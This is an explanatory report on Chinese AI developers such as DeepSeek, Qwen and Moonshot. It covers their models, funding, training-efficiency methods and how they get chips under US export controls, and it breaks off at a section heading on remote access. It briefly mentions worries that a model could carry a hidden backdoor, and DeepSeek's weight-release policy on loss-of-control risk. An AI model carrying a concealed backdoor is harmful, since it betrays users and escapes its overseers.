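# Chinese AI developers such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Moonshot, and why Western governments treat them as a strategic concern

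## The companies and their models

DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and Moonshot AI are Chinese developers of large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They are among more than a dozen competing Chinese organisations that build such models. DeepSeek became famous outside China in January 2025, when it released R1, a model that was good enough for many uses, cheap to run and free to download. Since then, DeepSeek and its domestic rivals have released models that are only months behind the best American ones, and Western governments have begun to treat the companies as a strategic concern.

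*Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), begins its account in late 2022. That October, the American government restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China. OpenAI launched ChatGPT a month later, and Chinese commentators asked why the breakthrough had not happened in China. Many Chinese labs first built on Llama, a model that the American company Meta had made available for download, and then developed their own models.

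### What it means to publish a model

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, also called parameters, which are the billions or even trillions of numbers that determine what it writes in response to a given text. To train a model, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through it while software repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. This can take thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. The weights then stay fixed, and using the model means running someone's question through them. Each answer takes very little chip time compared with training, but the total cost grows with millions of users.

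Software developers usually reach a model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to a model on someone else's computers. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, for example, Willison (2026) used one typed command to get a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle from Moonshot's newest model. Companies charge by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word or part of a longer one. Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens the model reads and $10 per million it writes. A 100,000-word novel is roughly 130,000 tokens, so having the model read it costs about 26 cents, and a 1,000-word summary adds about a cent.

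A closed model is available only through its developer's app or API, or through a host the developer has approved. The American company Anthropic, for example, keeps the weights of its Claude models and can change or withdraw a model at any time. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights online, where anyone can download, run and alter them.

Having a model's files does not guarantee having the hardware to run them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* is listed on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such files, with 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it takes up about 2.8 terabytes, and only an organisation with many AI chips can run it. Small models need less hardware. On 4 December 2026 Alibaba published Qwen4-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters. According to 凤凰网's *阿里正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026), a compressed version runs on a single consumer graphics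 card, the kind used in gaming computers.

Many developers, including Moonshot, publish a model's weights and also sell API access to it. Customers who use Kimi through Moonshot's API send their text to Moonshot, as they would with a closed model, while those who run the downloaded weights on their own machines do not. Much of the argument about security depends on this difference, but people who talk about "using a Chinese model" often don't say which they mean.

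"Open source" is too strong a name for most of these models, though politicians and journalists tend to use it. The 凤凰网 headline about Alibaba's small model did so, as did the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in a speech in July 2026. Open-source software comes with its source code, the instructions that programmers wrote, so an outsider can read how it works and rebuild it. An outsider can run published weights and train them further, but cannot reproduce them or find out what went into them, because the developer withholds the training data and often much of the training code. An August 2026 Nikkei Asia report carried by KrASIA noted that none of the Chinese models then under debate in Washington was fully open source, since all their developers withheld the training data. Few developers anywhere share that much, as Meinhardt and colleagues point out.

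Licences set further limits, though Chinese developers loosened theirs during 2025. DeepSeek's terms for V3, released in December 2024, restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use, but a month later the company released R1 under the MIT licence, which permits almost anything. Alibaba limited some of its 2024 models to research use, then released Qwen3 under the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 is slightly more restrictive, requiring any company with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to credit the model in its product.

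### DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot and their rivals

Liang Wenfeng launched DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou, in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer (Griessel, 2026, *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*). The company became well known for R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem step by step in writing before it answers. R1 did particularly well at mathematics. Its release frightened investors so much that the American chip maker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss in US stock market history.

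DeepSeek took no outside investment until June 2026, when a first round brought in about 51 billion yuan. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, traced a second round through company-registry records that came to light in November. Thirty-one new partners had joined an investment vehicle that now holds DeepSeek shares. The internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL have the largest stakes, which are equal, and the state-owned telecoms company China Mobile has a slightly smaller one. Press reports put the round at about 105.5 billion yuan, or $15 billion, at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, and attributed 27% of the money to state-owned investors.

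DeepSeek has not confirmed those sums, but the registry records fit them well. Its registered capital rose by about 21%, which would give the new investors roughly 17% of the enlarged company, and 105.5 billion is about 17% of 615.5 billion. Liang remains in control because he owns 99% of the firm that manages the new investors' vehicle. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that, in the month before the first round closed, Liang repeatedly told investors he was still pursuing artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most intellectual work. 刘 also relays reports that DeepSeek plans to file for a stock market listing in Shanghai by the end of 2026.

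A team at Alibaba Cloud, part of the publicly traded e-commerce group Alibaba, develops the Qwen family of models. Alibaba released the first, called Tongyi Qianwen, in April 2023. Qwen's reputation rests more on the breadth of its range than on any single launch comparable to DeepSeek's R1. Qwen3, released in April 2025, included eight language models with between 0.6 billion and 235 billion parameters, and Alibaba advertised support for 119 languages. By September 2025, Qwen had overtaken Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute Qwen's breadth to Alibaba's resources, since a company with its own data centres can maintain models in many sizes, whereas DeepSeek and Moonshot concentrate on one flagship at a time.

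Moonshot AI is a private start-up founded in 2023, and its investors include Alibaba and Tencent. It was worth about $4 billion in late 2025, before its biggest successes. Its chatbot and its models are both called Kimi. Kimi K2, released in July 2025, made the company known among programmers. Moonshot built the trillion-parameter model to write code and to act as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps with the help of other software. Kimi K3 reached a much wider public a year later. The Wire China reported that within a day of its release, K3 displaced Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at the top of a well-known leaderboard for web-page coding, which no Chinese model had done before. By the end of July 2026, the Trump administration had accused Moonshot of training K3 on American chips in breach of export restrictions.

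Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019. Alibaba, Tencent and state entities have funded it, and its best-known release of 2025 was GLM-4.5, in July. MiniMax was founded in 2021. It trades on the Hong Kong stock exchange, according to *MiniMax发布旗舰模型M4* (刘, 2026), a report on the launch of the company's new flagship model on 3 December 2026.

The companies share some investors but compete hard with one another, and they do not behave like a single national project. Tencent has invested in DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai while developing its own models, and Alibaba has backed Moonshot and Z.ai while offering Qwen as an alternative to both. When DeepSeek released a smaller model in September 2026, it advertised better test results than Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026) describes an industry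 that increasingly competes on price as well as ability.

### Releases since January 2025

The DeepSeek dates below come from the release log on the company's site for software developers, DeepSeek (2025).

- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek released R1.
- 11 July 2025: Moonshot released Kimi K2.
- 24 April 2026: DeepSeek released a preview of V4, its first new main generation since V3. The finished V4-Pro followed on 13 August.
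- 16 July 2026: Moonshot released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters.
- 10 September 2026: DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, with 552 billion parameters, and updated it on 17 October.
- 23 October 2026: Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to API customers. The weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November, the date of TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).
- 16 November 2026: Alibaba made Qwen4-Max generally available after a limited preview that had begun five days earlier, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). It has 2.4 trillion parameters, and Alibaba has kept its weights closed, unlike those of earlier Qwen flagships, as Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, observes.
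- 3 December 2026: MiniMax released M4, with 2.74 trillion parameters. The company has promised to publish the weights once safety evaluations are complete, according to TrustList's *MiniMax M4*.
- 4 December 2026: Alibaba published the weights of the small Qwen4-35B-A3B.

DeepSeek's most recent publication is a policy on releasing model weights. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes the December document, which covers four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, manipulation, and loss of control over the AI. In each area, DeepSeek will compare a new model with existing ones. If the new model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model, DeepSeek can publish the weights. If it equals or beats that model, the company requires further analysis, protective measures and internal approval. If it reaches the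 world frontier, DeepSeek will not publish the weights without documented evidence that the model stays safely short of the company's red lines. DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights, but Qwen4-Max is closed and M4's weights are waiting on safety tests, so the strongest Chinese models may not always be available to download.

### What Western policymakers worry about

Western policymakers voice several separate worries about these companies, and a measure that addresses one may do nothing about the others. The first is that the United States may be losing its technical lead. Trump administration officials say that Chinese companies have caught up by training their models on the answers of American ones. The second is that cheap or free models can take customers from American firms, even in the United States, where *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) found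 Chinese models gaining popularity. The third is that countries and companies that build on Chinese models might give Beijing leverage over them. A lawyer who spoke to Nikkei Asia, in a report carried by KrASIA, compared this dependence to China's "chokehold" on rare earths. The fourth is security, since a model might contain a hidden backdoor, or a service that runs in China might pass its users' data to the government. The fifth is that anyone, including criminals, can use a published model that is good at hacking, and its developer can hardly take the weights back once people have copied them. Moonshot evidently sees some merit in this concern, since *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company cut hacking material from the model's training data before publishing the weights. The last worry is that China's armed forces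 will use the models, or the expertise of the people who build them, for intelligence work, cyber operations and weapons.

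## How the models are trained with less computing power

Worry about a shrinking American lead took hold in January 2025 partly because of how little DeepSeek said it had spent on training. It estimated that the chip time for training V3, the model from which it made R1, cost $5.576 million. Meta had used eleven times as many chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites this comparison as evidence that AI would keep improving even if chips did not.

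As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter that handles a token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. The total for a training run is therefore about 6 × parameters used per token × tokens. A developer can reduce it by training a smaller model or using less text, but DeepSeek and its rivals mostly did so by building very large models in which most of the parameters are not used for any given token.

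### Mixture of experts

A dense model uses all its weights on every token. Each of its layers has an attention part, where a token draws on the tokens before it, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and holds most of the weights. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward part with many smaller networks, called experts. A router, which is a small set of weights, scores every expert for each token, sends the token to the few with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs in proportion to their scores. The router chooses again at every layer for every token, and the way it divides tokens among experts rarely matches human subjects such as law or chemistry.

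DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them on each token. Newer models use a smaller share of their parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion out of 1.6 trillion, according to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). In most of its layers, a router picks 6 out of 384 experts for each token, and one more expert handles every token. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 896 experts per layer. The router picks 16 of them for each token, and two more are always on. The model uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters on each token.

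Routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts. An expert that gets more tokens early in training improves faster and so receives even more. Because the experts sit on different chips, the chips with less-used experts sit idle until the busier ones finish. The older remedy was to penalise imbalance during training, but this also interferes with learning to predict text. For V3, DeepSeek gave each expert a score adjustment that is used only for routing, and raised or lowered it by a fixed step depending on how busy the expert was. Moonshot refined this method for K3. According to GenAI Assembling's newsletter article *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot's software calculates the right adjustment directly from the spread of recent scores, so it reacts faster when the load shifts.

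Mixture of experts reduces the arithmetic a model needs, but not the memory. Any token may need any expert, so all 671 billion parameters have to sit in chip memory, and tokens have to travel between chips to reach their experts. This was awkward for DeepSeek because the H800, the version of Nvidia's H100 chip made for the Chinese market, had slower links between chips. DeepSeek's engineers responded by sending tokens while the chips were computing. In V4 they divide the experts into waves, and while a chip computes one wave, the tokens for the next are already being sent. DeepSeek measured speed-ups of 1.5 to 1.73 times for ordinary use of the model, on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

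### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. With 37 billion active parameters, the rule of thumb gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

Llama 3.1 405B is dense, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

Training Meta's model took eleven times as much arithmetic as training DeepSeek's. The reported chip time differs by the same factor. Willison's *deepseek v3* gives 2.788 million hours for DeepSeek and 30.84 million for Meta. Dividing operations by hours gives almost the same speed for both companies, about 330 trillion operations per second on each chip. DeepSeek therefore used less chip time because its model needed less arithmetic, not because it got more out of each hour. Nearly all of the saving comes from using 37 billion parameters per token instead of 405 billion.

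*Rethinking LLM Advancement* mentions a suspicion that DeepSeek understated its training time. The speed from the same calculation, 330 trillion operations per second, is about a third of an H800's theoretical maximum with 16-bit numbers and a sixth of its maximum with the 8-bit numbers DeepSeek used for most of the work. DeepSeek could have lied about the number of tokens, but the hours it reported do not require implausibly high efficiency.

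To get from hours to dollars, DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour:

2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million.

Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* quotes a breakdown of the computing time used to train V3. Each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, or 3.7 days on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s. The main run took 2.664 million chip-hours, a little under two months. Another 124,000 went to teaching the model to handle longer texts and to post-training, which turns a predictor of text into a useful assistant.

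DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training V3 excludes earlier research and test runs, as the company disclosed. It also leaves out failed runs, staff, data and the purchase of the chips, since it is based on a hypothetical rent for a cluster DeepSeek owned. At an assumed $30,000 each, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million, eleven times that figure. The German technology site heise online relayed reports that DeepSeek had access to some 60,000 AI chips in all, and judged the $5.6 million to be a small part of the total cost. DeepSeek also trained V3 partly on the reasoning of an early R1-series model, and the figure excludes the cost of making that model.

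The $5.576 million is roughly what someone who already knew exactly what to do would pay to rent the chips for one training run. That is a sensible thing to measure, but in January 2025 many people took it for the cost of R1, or even of catching up with OpenAI. Many also compared it with the annual budget of an American laboratory, which covers a whole company rather than one training run. The fair comparison is with the same measure for Llama, about $62 million at $2 an hour per chip.

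### Attention with a smaller memory

Mixture of experts does not reduce the memory and computation that attention needs, which both grow with the length of the text. For every earlier token, each layer stores a key, which the model uses to determine whether that token is relevant, and a value, the content it passes on if so. These make up the key-value cache, which grows with each token and fills chip memory, limiting how many users one chip can serve. Computation grows faster than the cache because the model compares each token with all the tokens before it, so doubling the text quadruples the computation for attention.

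DeepSeek's first method for shrinking the cache of keys and values that a model stores for each token was multi-head latent attention, introduced with its V2 model in 2024. V3 has 128 attention heads per layer, and each head uses its own 128-number key and 128-number value. Storing them all would take 128 × 128 × 2 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. V3 instead stores a compressed summary of 512 numbers, from which it can recover what the heads need, and another 64 that record the token's position. That makes 576 numbers, under 2% of the full amount. The saving is smaller compared with most other developers' models, which had already cut their caches by letting groups of heads share keys and values. With eight such groups, the cache would hold 2,048 numbers per token in every layer, and DeepSeek's is a little over a quarter of that size.

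Compression makes each entry smaller, but the model still reads every entry. In 2025 DeepSeek added sparse attention. A small scoring network that needs little computation, called the indexer, first estimates which earlier tokens matter, and the main attention reads only those. V4 combines compression with sparse attention. In about half of its layers, the model merges every 4 tokens into one cache entry, and the indexer then picks the 1,024 most relevant entries. In the other layers, it merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads them all. Both kinds of layer also read the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, because recent words usually matter most. For a text of a million tokens, the main attention therefore reads about 1,150 entries in the first kind of layer and about 7,900 in the second, instead of a million.

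DeepSeek reports that at this length V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10% as much cache, even though it has more active parameters.

Moonshot and Alibaba went further and replaced most of the standard attention layers with linear-attention layers. These layers keep a single fixed-size table instead of a list of earlier tokens and update it as the model reads, so the computation per token stays the same however long the text gets. The simplest version adds each new key-value pair to the table, and the entries eventually blur together. Gated DeltaNet, the version in Qwen's models, looks up what the table already holds for the new key and adds only the difference between that and the new value. It also lets old content fade. Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention is closely related.

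A table of fixed size can't hold everything in a long document, so both companies keep one layer of full attention for every three linear ones. K3 has 69 linear layers and 24 full-attention layers of DeepSeek's compressed kind. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that three teams arrived at the three-to-one ratio independently. With equal numbers of each, the model wastes memory, and with seven linear layers to one, it starts to lose earlier information. Linear layers make inference more efficient, but the work also reports that the specialised code they need made Qwen3.5 harder to train further.

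In a test by Alibaba's Qwen team, designs that need less computing power than full attention did not reduce a model's quality, despite their cruder memory. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) compares three versions of a 25-billion-parameter model trained on the same 480 billion tokens. The version with full attention in every layer averaged 49.9% on nine benchmarks. A version in which three-quarters of the layers attended only to the last 128 tokens averaged 51.2%, and the version with Gated DeltaNet averaged 53.8%. These are small training runs by current standards, and the team cautions that they do not show which component causes the gain.

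Some design choices remain unsettled, including whether to keep the signal that marks each token's position. The Qwen team found that removing it did no visible harm in pre-training but made the finished model much more likely to generate text without stopping. Moonshot removed it from K3 anyway and relies on the fading in the model's linear layers to keep track of order.

### Smaller numbers and fewer restarts

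Chips can also do more if each number takes up less memory. Developers used to train with 16 bits per number. DeepSeek used 8 bits for most of V3's arithmetic, which halves the memory for those numbers and, in theory, doubles the speed. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so one unusually large number can cause all its neighbours to be rounded to zero. DeepSeek therefore divided the numbers into small blocks, each with its own scale, and kept the most sensitive calculations at higher precision.

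V4 and K3 store expert weights in 4 bits. Rounding the weights to 4 bits after training would damage the model, so both companies simulate the rounding during the later stages of training so that the model adapts to it. Including a small amount of space for scaling factors, K3 fits in about 1.5 terabytes, compared with 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. So far this mostly saves memory. DeepSeek says current chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit number no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers, though future hardware could in theory be a third more efficient at it.

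Training also wastes chip time when the model's error suddenly jumps, as it sometimes does, and engineers have to return to a saved copy and repeat days of work. One defence is a better optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes in the weights. The usual one, AdamW, adjusts each weight according to its own history. Muon treats a whole matrix of weights at once and evens out the update so that a few strong directions do not dominate. In *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot reported using a modified Muon for 15.5 trillion tokens without any such jumps. The Qwen team deliberately provoked jumps by making each update four times as large as it should be. Its old recipe produced 183 jumps per 10,000 steps, while its new one, with Muon and a redesigned connection between layers, produced none.

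DeepSeek also used Muon for V4 and still ran into repeated jumps, which came back even after it returned to a saved copy of the model. Routing tokens with a slightly older copy of the weights helped. This slows training by about 20% while it is on, so DeepSeek's software switches it on only after a jump. DeepSeek admits that it does not fully understand why this works. *Dion3* (2026) offers a partial explanation for Moonshot's smoother experience, covering only the extra computing work that Muon requires. Moonshot's many small experts keep the matrices small, and its way of dividing work among chips happened to suit the method.

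### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

R1's ability to reason came mainly from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This works best when the results are easy to check, as with a sum that has a known answer or code that must pass a set of tests.

The difficulty is to decide how good an attempt was relative to what one could expect. The standard method, which OpenAI researchers published in 2017, trains a second network to predict the reward, and that network is often as large as the model itself. In 2024 DeepSeek's researchers found a way to do without it. Their method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to the same problem and compares each answer with the rest of the group. The advantage of answer i, with reward r_i, is

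A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the model writes four answers and one is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. The right answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the right answer and lowers it for the tokens in the wrong ones, in proportion to the advantages. A cap on each update keeps one lucky answer from changing the model too much.

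If three of the four answers are right, each gets +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73, so the rarer outcome always gets the larger adjustment. If all four are right, or all wrong, every reward equals the mean, the model learns nothing, and the computing power used to write the answers is wasted. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time. The method also assigns credit crudely, because a bad step in a solution that reaches the right answer gets the same reward as the good steps.

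Generating answers, which can be tens of thousands of tokens long, takes most of the chip time in reinforcement learning. A smaller attention cache therefore reduces the chip time needed for this training as well.

DeepSeek still uses GRPO in V4, but now to train separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, instead of one model for everything. A single model then writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities the specialists would give each token. For tasks that no program can check, the model grades attempts against a written list of criteria, and DeepSeek trains it to grade well. Moonshot did something similar for K3, with nine specialist teachers covering three fields at three levels of effort. Both companies used their own models as teachers. Whether those models also learned from American ones is a separate dispute, covered later.

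During K3's training and testing, Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes for agent tasks. These small virtual computers let the model run programs and make mistakes safely.

### Where the methods came from

Few of the basic ideas came from Chinese developers. Google researchers showed in 2017 that a mixture of experts could make a language model much larger with little extra computation. Researchers at MIT and Nvidia published Gated DeltaNet in 2024, and Keller Jordan, an American researcher, published Muon with colleagues the same year. OpenAI previewed o1, the first prominent reasoning model, four months before DeepSeek released R1. In its V4 report, DeepSeek credits OpenAI with two small techniques for keeping numbers within bounds. The Qwen team credits Google DeepMind with a way to keep part of a model in cheap ordinary memory.

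DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention, GRPO and the specific indexer used in its sparse attention. Much of the other Chinese work involves getting known ideas to work at a scale nobody had publicly tried, which is harder than it sounds. For example, Muon had worked well on small models before Moonshot used it on one with a trillion parameters. The companies also build on each other's work quickly because they publish the details. K3 uses DeepSeek's compressed attention, and *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) describes a model that combines Moonshot's linear attention with DeepSeek's sparse attention.

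American laboratories use several of the same methods. Google has said that its Gemini 1.5 was a mixture of experts, and so are Meta's Llama 4 and the open-weight models OpenAI released in 2025. Those OpenAI models also store most of their weights in 4 bits. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle has trained models with GRPO. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reveal little about how their best models work, so it is hard to know what else they use. They may have adopted DeepSeek's attention method, or they may already have had something better. This weakens the claim that Chinese companies are more efficient than American ones, because the evidence for it compares V3 with a 2024 model that Meta chose to make dense. Nobody outside the closed laboratories can compare V3's efficiency with that of their best models.

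### Whether efficiency replaces chips

The Qwen report gives the clearest measure of the combined effect of these changes. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 125 billion parameters, not counting lookup tables held outside the AI chips, and uses 6 billion of them per token. Before post-training, it beat Alibaba's previous 397-billion-parameter flagship on eight of fourteen benchmarks and trailed by at most 2.6 points on the others. It used about a third of the active parameters and a third of the training text, so training it took about a ninth of the arithmetic. These are Alibaba's own tests of its own models, but even a saving well short of ninefold would be large for one company in a short time.

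Companies have used such savings to train flagship models with more computing power, rather than to reduce the number of chips they need each year. The last column of this table is calculated by applying the rule of thumb to the reported figures.

| Model | Parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 405 billion | about 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 |
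| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |

V4-Pro is far more capable than Llama 3.1 and took about a quarter of the arithmetic to train, though three times as much as V3. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), puts the gain in efficiency over K2 at about 2.5 times, meaning that K2's training methods would have needed about 2.5 times the computing power to reach the same quality. Moonshot still used more than three times as much computing power per token to train K3 as it had for K2. According to GenAI Assembling, the company argues in the report that open-weight developers had neglected model size, and that the gap to the best closed models would widen unless they caught up in size.

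Running the models also takes chips. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends running the model on 64 or more linked AI chips. Demand after the launch was so high that Moonshot ran short of computing power and had to stop accepting new subscribers. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng had already said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

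Efficiency has made each chip more useful to these companies, so they want more of them. How this affects American policy depends on the policy's aim. If the aim was to stop Chinese companies from ever building a model of a certain ability, efficiency works against it, because the number of chips needed to reach any given level keeps falling. DeepSeek needed only a couple of thousand weakened chips to train V3 to the level of 2024. If the aim is to keep American companies ahead, efficiency matters much less. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their methods, so an American laboratory with ten times the chips can apply those methods to all of them, while the closed laboratories don't publish their own. A Chinese company could still gain ground by keeping its best methods secret, or if extra computing power started to bring smaller returns. As long as neither happens, the number of chips each side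 can get remains one of the main limits on how close the race can be.

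## How the companies obtain chips under American export controls

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, and for most of that time its policy was to refuse by default. Chinese companies still train and run very large models, using chips they bought lawfully, smuggled chips, chips they rent in other countries and chips made in China.

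### What the controls restrict

BIS judges a chip mainly by its total processing performance, or TPP. This is the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100 manages about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

The October 2022 rule covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H800 had slower links, which kept it under the second limit. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link-speed test, so the H800 needed a licence too.

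Nvidia then designed the H20, which does about 15% as much arithmetic as the H100 but has faster memory. A chip generating text spends much of its time fetching weights and stored keys and values from memory, so the H20 was poor for training models but rather good for running them. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and in August agreed with Nvidia that the government would take 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, which does nearly seven times as much arithmetic as the H20, in exchange for a 25% cut.

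BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into law in January by replacing the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. The rule limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the quantity shipped to customers for use in the United States, and it requires buyers to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, including the B300 and GB300, stayed off limits.

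### Chips bought lawfully

DeepSeek's parent fund, High-Flyer, had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the first controls. The H800s could be exported to China legally under the 2022 rules, until the 2023 rules banned them. After that, the H20 was the largest lawful supply, and analysts estimated that Nvidia shipped about a million to China in 2024. A million H20s have only as much raw computing power as about 150,000 H100s, though they match considerably more H100s than that when running models.

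The American and Chinese governments both limit legal purchases of American chips. The American cap on H200 sales to China will barely grow once American buyers have moved on to newer chips. China discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025, partly to keep customers for Chinese chip makers. In January 2026 Chinese customs officials told shipping agents that the H200 could not enter the country, but the government later approved some purchases.

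### Smuggled chips

A smuggler typically has a company in a third country order servers for a data centre there, then sends the servers on to China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity have reached China. That is somewhat more than the planned capacity of OpenAI's huge campus in Abilene, Texas. The three work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry.

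Some of the evidence is public trade data. Taiwan, where most AI servers come from, records the country it ships goods to, while China records the country where the goods were made. Taiwan therefore counts a server sent to China through Malaysia as an export to Malaysia, and China counts it as an import from Taiwan. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. This proves only that servers reach China through other countries, which can be legal. The prices are stronger evidence, because the Indonesian and Malaysian trade figures imply an average of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, far too much for ordinary servers.

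Smuggling is clearly large, but nobody outside the trade knows its size to within a factor of two. Nanos and colleagues put the trade visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that would be about 220,000 chips, drawing perhaps 0.4 gigawatts with cooling. The rest of the 1.5 gigawatts must come from earlier years or from routes that appear only in the firm's private data. The same customs category also includes ordinary servers, and a lawful H200 server could look much like a smuggled one. The Center for a New American Security earlier estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

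Smuggled chips are expensive and come without Nvidia's support. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports a black-market price of $2.8 million for a rack of B300s. Chips bought in small lots from many sellers are also hard to combine into one large training cluster.

### Chips rented abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could usually rent the same chips in Malaysia without breaking American rules. BIS had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The chips stayed in Malaysia, and only the customer's data and the trained model's weights crossed the border.

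*中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing, describes a common arrangement that people in the industry call "train abroad, run at home". A company rents a cluster in Southeast Asia for training, which needs the best chips, and uses weaker chips in China to answer users. This was generally legal, but companies on the Entity List, Washington's list of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology, could not rent controlled chips without a licence. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025. Hiding the real customer behind a shell company was also an offence.

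The rules on owning chips abroad were less clear. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that selling advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary requires a licence wherever the subsidiary is. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that an 18-month gap in enforcement may have let foreign subsidiaries buy Blackwell chips, though Trump administration officials disputed whether the gap had existed.

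The number of chips that Chinese companies rent is even harder to estimate than the number smuggled. In the Malaysian state of Johor, contracted data-centre capacity grew from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts, according to figures Caijing cites. American cloud companies use some of this capacity, and not all of it holds AI chips. But Johor is only one state, and its capacity is large enough for rented chips to matter as much as smuggled ones.

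Moonshot's Kimi K3 made renting chips overseas a political problem. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that Moonshot had used a cluster of GB300 chips in Thailand to train its models and evade the controls. If Moonshot only rented the chips, it is not obvious which rule it broke. Earlier BIS guidance had warned cloud providers about Chinese customers only when the providers knew of a link to weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by early August BIS was mapping how Chinese companies legally rented chips overseas.

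### The remote-access rule of November 2026

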